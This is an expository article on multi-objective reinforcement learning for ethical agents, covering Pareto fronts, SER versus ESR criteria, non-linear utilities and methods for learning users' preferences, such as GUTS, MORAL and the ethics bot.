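# Normative requirements for multi-objective reinforcement learning agents: users, adaptivity, norms and other agents

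## Learning with several objectives, and the four requirements

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several competing goals. A common example is a self-driving car that should be fast, cheap to run and comfortable. The goals don't determine how much comfort a saved minute is worth, so someone has to choose the trade-off. When the agent's actions affect people, that choice is ethical as well as technical. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) reviewed the field from this ethical perspective in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* and proposed four features that an ethical MORL agent should have: it should serve its user, adapt to an evolving society, adhere to norms and account for other agents.

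### From one reward to several

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns by trial and error, shifting its policy towards a higher expected return. Each policy's expected return is a single number, so all policies can be ranked from worst to best.

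The multi-objective case changes the reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, describe the problem as a multi-objective Markov decision process with six ingredients, $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. The last ingredient, $\mathbf{R}$, returns a vector of $d \geq 2$ numbers at every step, one for each objective. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then a vector too:

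$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi, \mu\right]$$

Two such vectors need not have an order. One policy may be faster and the other more comfortable.

Engineers often avoid the problem by combining the objectives into a single reward in advance. For a reservoir with a power plant, they might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a penalty whenever farmers go short of water, then adjust the numbers until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is partly guesswork, since it tries only a few of the possible combinations, and that it leaves engineers to make a decision that belongs to someone else, in this case a government. Using a single reward also hides the reasons for an agent's choices. If a household robot breaks a vase, an agent with one reward can report only that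 swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the trade-off.

### Trade-offs as weights

A utility function $u$ turns a vector $\mathbf{V}$ into one number that measures how good that vector is for the user. The simplest kind is linear, $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V} = \sum_i w_i V_i$, where each weight $w_i$ in the vector $\mathbf{w}$ is the importance of objective $i$, and the weights sum to 1.

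Deschamps and colleagues work through the case of a passenger who watches the budget, is in no hurry and has recurrent back pain. This passenger puts a weight of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on cost saving and 0.4 on comfort. As the car approaches a speed bump it can brake, for a reward of [-0.4, 0.4, 2.1], or accelerate, for a reward of [5, -0.2, -1]:

- braking: 0.1 × (-0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.1 = -0.04 + 0.2 + 0.84 = 1
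- accelerating: 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × (-0.2) + 0.4 × (-1) = 0.5 - 0.1 - 0.4 = 0

So the car should brake. A passenger who is late for a train might prefer weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Braking then scores -0.07 and accelerating scores 3.88, although the car and road are the same.

Linear utilities are convenient because the agent can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and pass the resulting number to any ordinary learning algorithm. If nobody knows the weights beforehand, or if they will change, the agent instead has to prepare a set of policies from which someone can choose later.

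### Policies that no weights pick out

Some policies are out of the running whatever the user wants. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates another policy $\pi'$ when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff (\forall i: V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'}) \wedge (\exists i: V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'})$$

The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Users with linear utilities need only part of it. A convex coverage set contains, for every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, at least one policy that maximizes the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. An agent that stores such a set can look up a best policy as soon as it learns the weights.

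*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out a theorem that maximising a weighted sum of the objectives always leads to a Pareto-optimal policy if every weight is positive. But not every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a robot taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in A, for a return of (3, 0); serve one ride in A, drive to neighbourhood B and serve one ride there, for (1, 1); or drive to B at once and serve two rides there, for (0, 2).

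None of the three policies dominates another. Let $w$ be the weight on A, so that the returns score $3w$, $1$ and $2(1-w)$. For the balanced policy to score highest, $w$ must be at most 1/3 (otherwise three rides in A score more) and at least 1/2 (otherwise two rides in B score more). No weight satisfies both conditions, so the balanced policy lies on the Pareto front but outside the convex coverage set, and a city that wants both neighbourhoods served cannot obtain it by tuning weights. A non-linear utility can select it. For example, the geometric mean of the two counts, which economists call Nash social welfare, is 1 for the balanced policy and 0 for the other two.

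### The average run and the single run

If the taxi tosses a coin each day to choose between (3, 0) and (0, 2), its average return is (1.5, 1), which dominates (1, 1), but on any given day one neighbourhood has no taxi. Hayes and colleagues report more generally that, if the agent may randomise, a convex coverage set is enough to construct a best policy for every utility function that increases with each objective.

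Whether that matters depends on when one takes the average. Scalarized expected returns (SER) is the criterion that averages first and applies the utility function afterwards. Expected scalarized returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and averages the results:

$$\text{SER: } \max_{\pi}\; u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right) \middle|\, \pi\right]$$

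For a linear utility the two coincide, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utilities they can differ greatly. In an example from the review by Deschamps and colleagues, a delivery company's autonomous truck serves two large clients, A and B, and earns [1, 0] for a delivery to A and [0, 1] for a delivery to B. The company must keep both clients, so its utility is min(A, B), the number of deliveries to the client that gets fewer. Suppose one run has room for ten deliveries.

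| Policy | Returns of single runs | Utility under SER | Utility under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Serve one client per run, chosen at random | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | min(5, 5) = 5 | 0 |
| Alternate clients within each run | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The second policy looks perfectly fair on average, but it leaves one client with nothing on every run. SER gives it the same score as the third policy. Peng and colleagues point out that for concave utilities, which favour balance in this way, the ESR score can never exceed the SER score, so a high SER score guarantees nothing about individual runs.

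The right criterion depends on whether good outcomes can make up for bad ones. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can make up for late days with early ones, so SER is suitable. The other pays a fine for each late arrival and needs ESR. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once also needs ESR.

The choice between ESR and SER can also determine who bears a harm. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) simulates a month of work with toxic substances. Three workers with skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2 share three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus noise. The utility function counts each worker separately and drops steeply once that worker's monthly dose passes about 400. Under ESR, the agent learned to move workers between tasks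 so that all three stayed near the limit. Under SER, with the same utility function, it rotated the two skilled workers to keep them below the limit and let the least experienced worker exceed it. Mertens and colleagues offer the problem only as an illustration. They used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms.

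### Why non-linear utilities are harder to learn

Most reinforcement learning rests on the Bellman equation, which cuts a long problem into single steps: the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. The agent can ignore what it has already earned, since past reward adds the same amount to every option. Under a non-linear utility it no longer does. Write $\mathbf{R}^-$ for the reward collected so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ for the reward still to come. Then in general

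$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)\right] \neq u(\mathbf{R}^-) + \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{R}^+)\right]$$

Peng and colleagues illustrate why the right action in the same state depends on the past, using a utility that multiplies two objectives. The agent can choose between a future reward of (1, 1) and one of (10, 0). If only future rewards count, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent already has (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second is better.

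Their remedy is to make the past part of what the agent looks at. The value function takes the current state $s$, the accumulated reward $\mathbf{R}_{acc}$ and the number of steps left $t$. When no steps remain it equals the utility of what the agent has accumulated, and before that

$$V^*(s, \mathbf{R}_{acc}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\; V^*(s', \mathbf{R}_{acc} + \gamma^{T-t}\mathbf{R}(s,a), t-1)$$

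where $T$ is the length of the run. This restores step-by-step computation at a price. Accumulated reward can take endlessly many values, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In a simulated taxi problem with five passenger queues the method reached a Nash welfare of 2.31. The best rival, a learner that also tracked past reward, reached 1.18, and a linearly weighted agent scored 0. The advantage was not uniform. When the utility was the minimum of two objectives, as with the delivery truck, simply following the best policy for one queue and then the best policy for the other within the same run scored 4.07 against 3.00. Peng and colleagues ran their tests with a coarser grid than their guarantee requires, which may be the reason.

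SER causes a different difficulty, which Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) explain in *AETDICE*. The value of an action depends on the average return of the whole policy, so the agent cannot improve its policy one state at a time. In their small example, utility is the sum of the logarithms of the objectives, and SER, ESR and a weighted sum each lead to different behaviour. The SER optimum is a fifty-fifty mix of two extreme actions. The utility of its average return is log 25, but its average utility across runs is only log 9. The ESR optimum is a third, balanced action, which scores log 16 on both measures and would not be chosen under any weighted sum. Their proposed algorithm handles both criteria by adding accumulated reward to the state and optimising how often the policy visits each combination of state and action.

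Good policies for non-linear utilities may thus need memory, randomisation or both, and *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) reports the same for Pareto-optimal policies in general. According to *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), memory is unnecessary for expected discounted returns if policies may randomise, because policies that depend only on the current state can then reach every Pareto-optimal vector. Randomising can still be unacceptable in practice. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, and that nobody should run a dam on a policy that might randomly open the gates and drain the reservoir.

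*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for problems about long-run average cost, one can find both the exact front and the optimum of a non-linear utility without explicitly solving any single-objective problem. Deschamps's doctoral work addresses ESR with many objectives. According to *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a summary from his laboratory, LIRIS, more compact representations often suffice, and his method matches or improves on existing ones while the computational resources it needs grow with the square of the number of objectives instead of exponentially.

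### Machine ethics and the four requirements

Researchers in machine ethics try to make artificial agents behave acceptably by the standards of an ethical framework that people have chosen. They want agents to consider ethics when making decisions, not merely to have constraints that block bad actions. The standards come from normative ethics, in which Deschamps and colleagues distinguish three schools. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes, virtue ethicists by the values that motivate it, and deontologists by whether it complies with a list of principles. Reinforcement learning leans towards consequentialism because it maximises future reward. The review suggests that MORL could also model virtue ethics, with one component of the reward for each virtue. Rules are harder to fit into MORL, and in 2024 the three reviewers knew of no method that brought deontological ethics into it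 from an explicitly moral perspective.

They drew their four requirements from the machine ethics literature and from the trouble that naive MORL algorithms could cause in the real world:

- The user requirement asks the agent to prioritise user experience. Most MORL algorithms return one policy or a set of policies and leave the user to find the utility function or pick from the set, which is hard with more than three objectives because nobody can easily picture the front. A user-centred method helps people to make informed decisions with little mental effort.
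- The adaptivity requirement asks the agent to adapt to an evolving society. The owner of a car may have an emergency, and a robot taxi carries a new passenger every hour. On a longer scale, society may come to care about something that was never among the objectives, such as environmental impact, and the agent should take it on without losing what it has learned.
- The norm requirement asks the agent to adhere to a set of norms. Self-driving cars should obey local traffic rules so that they are safe and human drivers can predict them, and for some applications only a guarantee will do.
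- The other-agents requirement asks the agent to account for the other actors, artificial and human, that it will meet once it leaves the laboratory.

Deschamps and colleagues offer the four requirements as "pointers for researchers" and say that they are not an exhaustive list of what an ethical agent needs. They also warn that the requirements can contradict each other, for instance when a user's preferences are incompatible with the norms the agent ought to follow. The review sorts existing methods by the requirements they meet, but it does not rank the four or derive them from a theory of ethics, so they are best read as a well-motivated checklist. Two of them, the evolution of objectives and the presence of other agents, were already on Hayes and colleagues' list of open technical problems.

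### Why several objectives do not make an agent aligned

A vector reward can have separate components for safety, comfort and equity, which the algorithm then balances. The argument that this leaves much of the ethical problem unsolved has four premises.

1. Someone has to choose the objectives. An agent learns nothing about a harm that no component measures. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as one total. Only when the planners inspect a map do they notice high levels around a school, and they have to split the objective in two. Including every conceivable objective from the start is hardly practical. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives and that most work considers two to four, while one well-known psychological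 theory of basic human values has ten.

2. Someone has to set the trade-off. Value vectors order policies only partly, and the Pareto front of a self-driving car can hold a reckless policy as well as a timid one. The utility function comes from outside the algorithm, and so does the choice between SER and ESR. One might reply that an algorithm can compute the whole front and let the user choose. That puts the decision in better hands, but someone still has to take it.

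3. Someone has to update both. People change their minds, governments change, and objectives turn out to be missing. Learning algorithms can now follow such changes to some extent. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes methods that adapt to changing non-linear preferences or to new objectives, and in both cases the current preferences still reach the agent from outside.

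4. Someone has to consider the people whom nobody asked. A utility function measures how good an outcome is for the user, and the pedestrian beside the car is not the user. Vamplew and colleagues state two conditions for an agent that is to serve a diverse group: the objectives must cover everything that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect the interests of all. A learning algorithm secures neither by itself. Even a separate objective for each person may not be enough, since all three workers in the toxicity example had one.

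If the premises hold, an agent can solve its multi-objective problem perfectly and still do harm, because the solution is perfect only relative to the objectives and utility function that people supplied. The user requirement mainly addresses the second premise, and the adaptivity requirement the third. The norm and other-agents requirements address the fourth, since norms are one way for people who are absent from a decision to limit it. No requirement is devoted to the first premise. The adaptivity requirement covers objectives that turn up later, but who draws up the original list remains open, and in practice the designer usually does.

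None of this is a reason to return to a single reward, because all four premises apply there too and the trade-offs are harder to see once an engineer has combined them into one number. Vamplew and colleagues therefore treat MORL as a useful tool for alignment, and the summary of Deschamps's thesis calls it a suitable foundation that still needs additional properties.

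## Learning what a user wants

An agent with a set of good policies still has to choose one to run, and the best choice depends on a utility function the agent does not have. Under the user requirement, users should be able to make informed decisions with little mental effort. Deschamps and colleagues also want users to have agency. They set no threshold for any of these aims.

Research on preference elicitation offers part of a test. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, measure how much utility a user loses while the agent is still learning. If the agent takes action $a(t)$ at step $t$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_a$ is the average reward vector of action $a$, the expected user regret over $T$ steps is

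$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\boldsymbol{\mu}^*) - u(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a(t)})\right]$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}^*$ is the vector that the user would like best. By this standard a good agent keeps regret low and asks few questions. But low regret is compatible with no agency at all, since an agent that silently guessed right would have a regret of zero.

### Accepting weights, helping to choose, inferring

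The simplest agent accepts a weight vector from its user, but choosing the weights is hard. To set meaningful weights, the user has to know, for example, whether the agent counts costs in euros or cents. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) add in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that people find it unnatural to express preferences as numbers, and that the numbers they give vary with their mood. Hayes and colleagues describe an early alternative from 2011, in which the user names a target point, such as a desired combination of speed and cost, and the agent mixes simple policies to bring its average reward as close to the target as possible.

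Other agents help the user choose a policy. Zeng's (2025) Delft master's thesis, *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, describes a method in which the user picks a favourite in each training round from the policies found so far. The algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on the favourite, though the user can return to an older policy that this search would exclude. Neither the user nor the system has to specify a utility function. With simulated users, the method converged faster than non-interactive training when preferences leaned heavily towards one objective. However, it can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy although a better one exists elsewhere.

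The most ambitious agents infer the utility function from what the user says or does. They build a user model that they can apply to choices the user has never seen.

### The ethics bot

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest statement of this last idea. Their "ethics bot" is a program that determines a person's moral preferences by analysing many thousands of pieces of information about that person's acts, taken from the internet and the person's own devices. It then instructs the person's machines to follow those preferences. If someone buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives money to the Sierra Club (an environmental organisation) and never buys Styrofoam cups, the bot would conclude that this person cares about the environment. It would then have the car refuel only with environmentally friendly petrol, run the air conditioning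 only on hot days and switch off the engine at stops. Etzioni and Etzioni regard the Nest thermostat as a very simple ethics bot already in use. It observes for a week how warm a household likes its rooms, then heats to that temperature when someone is at home and saves energy when nobody is.

They argue that machines are not moral agents, and that programming a moral philosophy into them would fail because every such philosophy sometimes recommends acts that many people find unacceptable. The law settles much of what a car ought to do, and the car should obey it. The remaining choices are personal, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker. Owners could set these preferences in a menu, but studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology show that most people keep the default setting, even when the choice is a plain yes or no. They therefore conclude that a program should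 infer owners' preferences from their behavior.

One objection is that some people have harmful preferences, so the bot might tell the car to speed past a school because its owner does. Etzioni and Etzioni reply that the bot covers only choices the law leaves open, and that society has decided, rightly or wrongly, that these choices are not significantly harmful. They need this restriction, since they reject the idea of cars learning ethics by watching drivers in general because the cars would learn what is common, including speeding and tailgating.

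The restriction works less well for decisions that are partly legal and partly personal. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, but an owner who strongly respects others will keep further away than the law demands. Etzioni and Etzioni would let the ethics bot set this distance, so a pedestrian's safety would depend partly on the character of the car's owner. The bot may also misread motives. People buy a Prius to save money on fuel as well as to protect the environment, and a thrifty owner would be annoyed if the car chose more expensive petrol. The bot asks for almost no effort, but its user doesn't make an informed decision either, because the bot decides for them. Etzioni and Etzioni call ethics bots a research agenda rather than a finished product. Existing methods are narrower. They start from a short list of objectives, or from demonstrations of a task, and estimate how one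 user trades one objective against another.

### What one answer tells the agent

Most of them learn from comparisons. Suppose there are two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to 1, and the user prefers the outcome (3, 1) to (1, 2). If utility is linear, then

$$3w_1 + w_2 > w_1 + 2w_2 \;\Rightarrow\; 2w_1 > w_2 \;\Rightarrow\; 2w_1 > 1 - w_1 \;\Rightarrow\; w_1 > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

One answer has ruled out a third of the possible weights. A good second question splits the remaining range in the middle, at $w_1 = 2/3$, and asking the user to choose between (3, 1) and (0, 7) does this. If the user prefers (0, 7), then $7w_2 > 3w_1 + w_2$, which gives $w_1 < 2/3$, so the weight lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Each further question chosen this way halves the range again.

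This reasoning has no room for mistakes. If the user clicked on the wrong outcome, the agent has excluded the true weight for good. A noise model avoids this by making the wrong answer unlikely instead of impossible. The Bradley-Terry model, a common choice, gives the probability that a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ prefers outcome $\mathbf{a}$ to outcome $\mathbf{b}$ as

$$P(\mathbf{a} \succ \mathbf{b} \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b})}}$$

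Mistakes are then frequent when two outcomes are almost equally good and rare when they are far apart. The agent multiplies the probability of each candidate weight by the probability of the answer under that weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With three candidates that are equally likely at the start, the same two answers give:

| Candidate $w_1$ | At the start | After (3, 1) beats (1, 2) | After (0, 7) beats (3, 1) |
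|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The middle candidate is the most probable, as it should be. But the candidate weight 0.1, which strict reasoning ruled out after the first answer, still has a probability of 0.35. For a user with that weight, the first two outcomes differ by only 0.7 in utility, so under the model such a user picks the worse one a third of the time.

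### Ranking and comparing outcomes

Zintgraf and colleagues wanted to find a user's favourite among already computed policies without assuming that utility is linear. They model the utility function with a Gaussian process, which assigns a normal distribution to the utility of every outcome. The mean is the current best guess, and the variance measures how uncertain that guess is. The system asks the user to compare two outcomes, updates the model with the answer, and selects the next outcome by its expected improvement on the best one so far. It selects only from outcomes that some policy can achieve, because showing impossible ones would waste the user's time and raise false hopes.

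Two techniques help when the user has answered only a few questions. For the first five questions, the model starts from the assumption that utility is linear with equal weights. This speeds up the search at first but hinders it if kept for longer. The system also adds comparisons that the user never sees, between each outcome and two imaginary ones, which are the best possible and the worst possible on every objective. Every user would answer these the same way, so the model can learn from them that more of each objective is better.

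The main question was which type of query to give the user. In a pairwise query, the user compares the current winner with one new outcome. In a ranking query, the user inserts the new outcome into an ordered list of all earlier ones. After five outcomes, both have produced four direct comparisons, but only the ranking gives the order of every pair. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried a clustering query, in which the user picks the best outcome and sorts the rest into groups, and a query in which the user ranks only the top few.

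The first experiment simulated users with five objectives and averaged 100 runs. Pairwise queries led to lower utility than all the other query types, especially when answers were noisy, and full ranking was generally best. The results with people were less clear. Fifty participants recruited online searched for a job among offers that differed in salary, days of work from home and length of probation. In the one minute they had for each query type, they answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 of the others, and they reached similar utility with all types. They most often felt that the system understood them when they used pairwise queries, yet most preferred ranking as a tool. Each participant answered on behalf of a persona whose tastes the researchers had described, so the study tested how well people can apply given preferences, not how well they can report their own.

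A trial with the city of Amsterdam used real preferences. Simulations of rush hour in a busy area had produced 256 traffic-control settings scored on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. Removing dominated settings left 75. Two municipal experts searched these using both ranking and pairwise queries. They needed at most 22 queries and preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different ones with pairwise queries, so at least one expert's favourite changed with the query type. Two people are too few to prove much, but the trial gives a reason to doubt that the final choice simply reveals a preference the user already had.

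### Asking while learning

Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the agent has finished learning before it consults the user. In many applications, however, the agent is already in use while it learns, so poor decisions have consequences. Roijers and colleagues give the example of an ambulance service that has to deploy ambulances before it knows how well each strategy performs on response time, fuel cost and driver stress. They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a learning problem without changing states, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions (or "arms") and observes a random reward, which here is a vector. An earlier algorithm, interactive Thompson sampling, could learn the user's preferences at the same time as the rewards, but only for linear utilities. Their Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS) also handles nonlinear ones.

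At each step GUTS does the following:

1. It draws a plausible average reward vector for every arm from its current beliefs and discards the dominated arms.
2. It draws two plausible utility functions from a Gaussian process that it has fitted to the user's past answers.
3. It finds the best arm under each of the two functions.
4. If these are different arms, it considers asking the user to compare them.
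5. It plays the best arm under the first function and records the reward.

The fourth step limits the number of questions. If both utility functions favour the same arm, GUTS doesn't ask, because the remaining uncertainty about the user doesn't affect the decision. As answers accumulate, the two functions disagree less often. GUTS also asks only if a statistical test (Hotelling's $T^2$, with a threshold of 0.01 in the experiments) shows that the rewards of the two arms differ, since an apparent difference early on might be due to chance. A waiting period after each question gives the user a rest.

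Deschamps and colleagues describe the number of queries as provably limited, but Roijers and colleagues show only empirically that both regret and the number of queries grow much more slowly than the number of actions. GUTS also applies the utility function to the average reward of an arm, as under the SER criterion, so it doesn't suit a user who needs every run to go well. A bandit is also a much simpler problem than driving a car, because it has no sequence of states to plan through.

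### Rewards from demonstrations, weights from answers

So far the designer has supplied the objectives. *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), by Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), learns them from people instead.

The first step is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. For each of several experts who demonstrate how to behave, one neural network learns to tell the expert's actions from those of an imitating policy, while the policy learns to make its actions indistinguishable from the expert's. The network yields a reward function that favours what the expert does. With $k$ experts, the agent gets a reward vector of $k$ components, and the designer can add a hand-written component for the main task. MORAL divides each learned reward by the return of its imitating policy, so that a single answer doesn't swing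 the result just because one reward function has large values.

The second step finds the weights. MORAL starts with a uniform distribution over non-negative weights and trains a policy on the average weighted reward. It then shows a user two runs of the policy, updates the distribution with the Bradley-Terry model as in the table above, and continues training with the new average. To choose a question, it looks among pairs of recent runs $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ for the pair with the highest value of

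$$\min\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1 - P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \mathbf{w})],\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1 - P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid \mathbf{w})]\Big)$$

This is the minimum amount of probability that the answer will remove. The two questions in the table score 0.40 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights and with a bonus for randomness, the best policy is the one with the smallest weighted average divergence from the experts' behaviour. The weights thus determine how closely the agent should follow each expert.

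In the emergency experiment, an agent moves on a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A run lasts 75 steps, and the hand-written reward gives 0.1 for every step at the extinguisher and nothing for rescues. The agent had to learn the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations. A simulated user then compared pairs of runs, always preferring the one with more people saved and, in a tie, the one with more firefighting. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on firefighting. After 10 answers, it saved everyone consistently but fought the fire less. For comparison, Peschl and colleagues trained another agent by deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which fits a single reward model to comparisons. With 1,000 answers, that agent saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 on firefighting. It had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written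 reward, so the difference in results reflects that missing information as well as the method.

The delivery experiment has a 16 × 16 grid, runs of 50 steps and three active goals: delivering packages to 12 locations, helping 12 people and cleaning 12 dirty tiles. The grid also contains eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and another from an agent that cleaned, and both agents avoided the vases. Simulated users wanted the three goals in fixed proportions, such as 3 : 1 : 1, and Peschl and colleagues tried every combination of the numbers 1 to 3. With 25 answers from each user, most of the resulting policies matched the requested proportions almost exactly. The measure compares only proportions, so a run with six deliveries, two people helped and two tiles cleaned scores the same as one with three, one and one.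 The number of broken vases rose with the weight on deliveries, because the hand-written delivery reward did not account for them.

Peschl and colleagues also tested an adversarial user. They dropped the delivery reward and had the simulated user prefer, in all 25 answers, whichever run broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell over three training runs, probably because the learned rewards all penalize breaking them. If each reward assigns some penalty $c_i > 0$ to a broken vase, the combined penalty $\sum_i w_i c_i$ is positive for any non-negative weights that are not all zero. The user can therefore choose between the experts but cannot reverse a preference they all share.

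As Deschamps and colleagues note, this evidence is not proof. Peschl and colleagues themselves say that the protection holds only if every component of the reward leads to safe behaviour on its own. The main delivery experiment did not meet that condition, so a hostile user could have caused more vases to break by pushing the weight towards deliveries.

Users may also be honest but careless. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the policies matched the intended preferences much less well, though adding more noise had a smaller effect. Even with 30% random answers, carefully chosen questions led to slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. All of these tests used simulated users, and Peschl and colleagues expect human feedback to be less consistent.

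### Weights from demonstrations alone

The fourth method, DWPI (2023), infers the user's weight vector from demonstrations of the user's own behaviour in the environment, according to Deschamps and colleagues, so the user doesn't have to answer questions. This suits people who find it easier to demonstrate a task, such as driving, than to answer questions about it.

The robot taxi from the previous section, with its possible returns of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), illustrates what a demonstration can reveal. Let $w$ be the weight on neighbourhood A. If a driver demonstrates (3, 0), then $3w \geq 2(1-w)$ and $3w \geq 1$, so $w$ is at least 0.4. This does not show that the driver cares mostly about A, because a driver who weights the neighbourhoods equally would do the same. No weight makes (1, 1) the best option, so any method that infers only weights must treat a driver's choice of it as an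 error, even when that choice is deliberate and fair.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

These methods date from before 2025, and newer work has mostly changed the kinds of feedback users can give. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) surveys several approaches. In some, users give feedback under a weighting that the agent supplies. In others, they give feedback on one objective at a time, or are assumed to apply unknown weights before answering. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) lets users of a bandit algorithm state high-level preferences in natural language, which the system converts into partial rankings of the objectives. The algorithm has a proven regret bound.

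Drago and colleagues themselves let the user decline to choose. Their user sees two runs and may prefer the first, prefer the second, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. Earlier systems usually discarded a refusal to choose as noise. Drago and colleagues treat it as information, because people often hesitate precisely where objectives conflict. They assume that the user judges each run on $d$ separate criteria. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the vector of differences between the two runs, the four answers get the scores

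$$h_{\succ} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\prec} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\approx} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\parallel} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \beta$$

and the probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The standard deviation is large when one run is much better on one criterion and much worse on another. Take the earlier outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 2) as the user's judgements, so that $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (2, -1)$, and set $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. The model then predicts "incomparable" with probability 0.68 and a preference for (3, 1) with probability only 0.13. If the first run were better by 2 on both criteria, the probability of preferring it would be 0.73.

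The conclusion $w_1 > 1/3$ therefore depended on forcing the user to answer. But allowing refusals has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four answers sensibly gives a convex learning problem, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best fit. Their method also recovers a reward vector but not a trade-off, so someone still has to choose from the Pareto front.

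### Do choices reveal preferences?

Apart from these refusals, the methods that infer preferences assume that one stable utility function underlies a user's choices in every situation and that departures from it are random. Deschamps and colleagues warn that this assumption may be wrong, citing a 2008 article by the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian on the gap between the preferences people's behaviour shows and those they really have. The review suggests that, as algorithms improve, this gap may become what limits user satisfaction.

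Some of the gap between what people choose and what they want comes from mistakes, such as a wrong click, and some comes from limited attention. Etzioni and Etzioni reject option menus because most people keep the default, but that finding also counts against their own proposal, a program that infers users' preferences from their choices. If a person's pension plan, phone settings and energy contract are mostly defaults, what the program infers will mostly reflect the choices of the companies that set them.

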